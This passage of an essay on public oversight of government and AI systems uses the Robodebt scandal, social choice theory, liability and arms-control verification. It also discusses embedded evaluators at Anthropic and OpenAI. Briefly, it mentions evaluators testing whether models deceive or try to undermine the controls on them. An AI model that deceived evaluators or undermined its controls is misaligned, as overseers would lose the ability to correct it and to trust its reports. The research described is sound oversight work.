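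A government's own systems need oversight from bodies that ministers do not direct, such as courts, the legislature and auditors who report to it. An outside firm is a poor check if its client decides what it examines. The Department of Human Services hired the accounting firm PwC in 2017 to help with Robodebt's operational problems, and the scheme continued.

### Combining what people want

"The public approves" sounds like one decision, but it covers many, and people disagree about each of them. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. They find choices that the public might want to influence throughout a system's development:

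- whether anyone should build a system for this purpose, and what standards it must meet
- which data developers collect, and which data they exclude
- who labels the data, and what happens when the labellers disagree
- which kind of model they use, which affects its energy use and how well people can understand it
- what they train the model to achieve, and which values it should follow
- whether the finished system has met the agreed standards
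- which sources and principles guide it once it is in use

A legislature that votes only on the first of these could approve "software to assess benefits claims" and leave the company to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is. Many voters would have opinions on that question, even though few have opinions about model architectures.

Combining the opinions is difficult even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose a panel of 99 citizens has to choose the benefits software's top priority: avoiding wrongful refusals, overpayments or delays. The panel splits into three equal groups.

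| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 citizens | Refusals | Delays | Overpayments |
| 33 citizens | Overpayments | Refusals | Delays |
| 33 citizens | Delays | Overpayments | Refusals |

The panel ranks refusals above delays, delays above overpayments, and yet overpayments above refusals, each by 66 votes to 33. Whichever priority the panel adopts, two-thirds of its members would prefer another one. If the panel votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left until last will win. An official who sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result while appearing neutral.

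Better voting rules cannot remove the difficulty entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, any method of turning people's rankings into a group ranking will sometimes break at least one of two modest conditions, unless it makes one person a dictator. The first condition is that if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too. The second is that the group's choice between A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

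Questions are easier for the panel to settle when the answer is a number, such as the highest acceptable rate of wrongful refusals. If each citizen prefers figures closer to her own ideal, majority preferences cannot form a cycle in which every option loses to some other. Bachmann and colleagues suggest taking the median in such cases, because one person's extreme answer cannot move it far. Putting questions to the public in this form would help where possible, though someone still has to choose which numbers to ask about.

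The same theory offers tests for finished systems. Bachmann and colleagues write a system as f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is the input, each P is what one person or group says it wants, and Y is the output. One test, called participation, requires that nobody get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. Some voting rules fail this test, a problem known as the "no-show paradox". In an AI system, a claimants' group might say it cares about speed, then find that the software refuses people faster. Since AI systems are too complex to guarantee perfect behaviour, researchers would count how often a system fails the test.

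The framework does not settle who gets a vote or whether people the system affects more should count for more. It also treats the company that controls the system as a separate party, because the company decides what f is. Everyone else's preferences matter only if the company chooses to use them or someone can force it to.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders cannot hold an AI company to its promises without knowing what happens inside it. In the autumn of 2026, two leading companies began to let independent evaluators in. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but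 it can remove confidential information from them.

The first results show how much this exception can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, and METR had the right to disclose that its findings depended on missing evidence. But readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most. A public regulator could see the full evidence in confidence, as bank supervisors do, and act on it.

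OpenAI announced narrower arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations each work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team may publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

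OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. He hopes it will lead to fuller access.

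At Anthropic, at least, evaluators have better access to evidence than the Ombudsman had in Robodebt, but they have no power to block a decision. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic could release it anyway, and METR could only object in public. Evaluators work under a contract with the company and lack the legal authority of a bank examiner. Publicity puts some pressure on a company that depends on its reputation, but a legislature could do more by requiring an independent assessment before release and letting a regulator delay the release if the results were bad.

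### Paying for the harm

Legal liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, can influence a company even when no inspector is present. But it is hard to use, and winning damages for distress is much harder than recovering money that was wrongly taken. In the Robodebt litigation, the victims' strongest claim was that the government had enriched itself with money it had no right to take. They also claimed negligence, meaning that the government had carelessly caused them loss and distress. The judge thought this claim weak because he doubted that the government owed them a legal duty of care when it raised the debts.

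The case settled in 2021 for A$112 million on top of the refunds. The victims' lawyers later appealed, and in June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the payments that need individual assessment should begin in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. The victims probably could not have sued if their lawyers had charged them whether or not they won.

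Liability also deters governments less than companies, because taxpayers pay the bill. A company's owners pay from their own money, so they have more reason to test a product first. But they can lose no more than the company is worth. If a firm worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of harm, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the damage. Compulsory insurance would help with large but familiar risks, since insurers would charge careless firms more. It would help less with a catastrophe that no insurer could afford, so the most dangerous systems need permission beforehand as well as liability afterwards.

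A victim also has to prove who caused the harm. When a benefits office uses one company's model inside another company's software, each of the three can blame the others. A law could make the office pay the claimant first and let it recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault. The claimant would not have to understand the supply chain, and the office would have a reason to buy from suppliers that keep good records.

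### Cost and delay

Reviews cost money and delay useful software, but a failed system can cost far more. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) reports that Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion. The whole package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. If reviewing a system cost A$2 million, reviews would pay for themselves by preventing one failure of that size in every 1,200 systems.

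Still, most software is less dangerous than Robodebt, and a six-month delay harms claimants whom a better system would have paid correctly. Canada's levels of impact partly address this problem, because low-risk tools such as spelling checkers should not need a public hearing. Small trials can reduce the delay further by collecting evidence while the review continues. Robodebt had a limited release to about 1,000 people, but the department expanded it to 20,000 letters a week without evaluating it properly or fixing known faults. A rule that somebody independent must examine a system's trial before the system expands would have delayed Robodebt by a few months.

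### Capture by industry

A regulator can gradually come to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline to do an audit.

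The people best able to examine an advanced model have often worked with the people who build such models. Changing who appoints and pays evaluators would be better than banning everyone with such connections, which would leave evaluators who are independent but easy to fool. AI companies could pay a levy to a public body, which would choose the evaluators, rotate them and make them wait before taking a job at a company they had examined. This would stop companies from replacing critical evaluators with friendlier ones.

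Public bodies can be captured too, and the oversight of Robodebt failed without any company corrupting it. Several bodies with separate powers are safer than one. A department that misleads an ombudsman may still lose in court if the court can order it to produce its documents.

### Competition between states

The last objection, that reviewing AI systems will make a country fall behind those that do not, is untrue for most public decisions. Australia would have lost nothing to a foreign rival by spending a year checking how it calculated welfare debts. Hospitals, schools and courts mostly do not compete with those in other countries either.

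The objection is much stronger for developing the most advanced models and for weapons, where a government may fear that delay will give a rival a lasting advantage. It may still accept limits if it can check that the rival is keeping to them. Dario Amodei, in a passage that Gyges quotes, calls embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of companies' promises to slow down together. In principle, governments could use them the same way. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

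AI would be harder to inspect, because a model can be copied to another site over a network, and each side would worry that the other's inspectors were stealing its methods. The big data centres used for training are easier to find and count. Inspectors might begin by verifying how much computing power each side was using, which would reveal less about its methods than access to the models. Until rivals agree to something like this, each government will have to decide how much risk from its own systems it will accept to keep up with the others. A legislature can at least insist on making that decision itself, using evidence from evaluators chosen by neither the laboratories nor the military. This will be easier while governments still depend on people's work, before people have lost much power through the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear.
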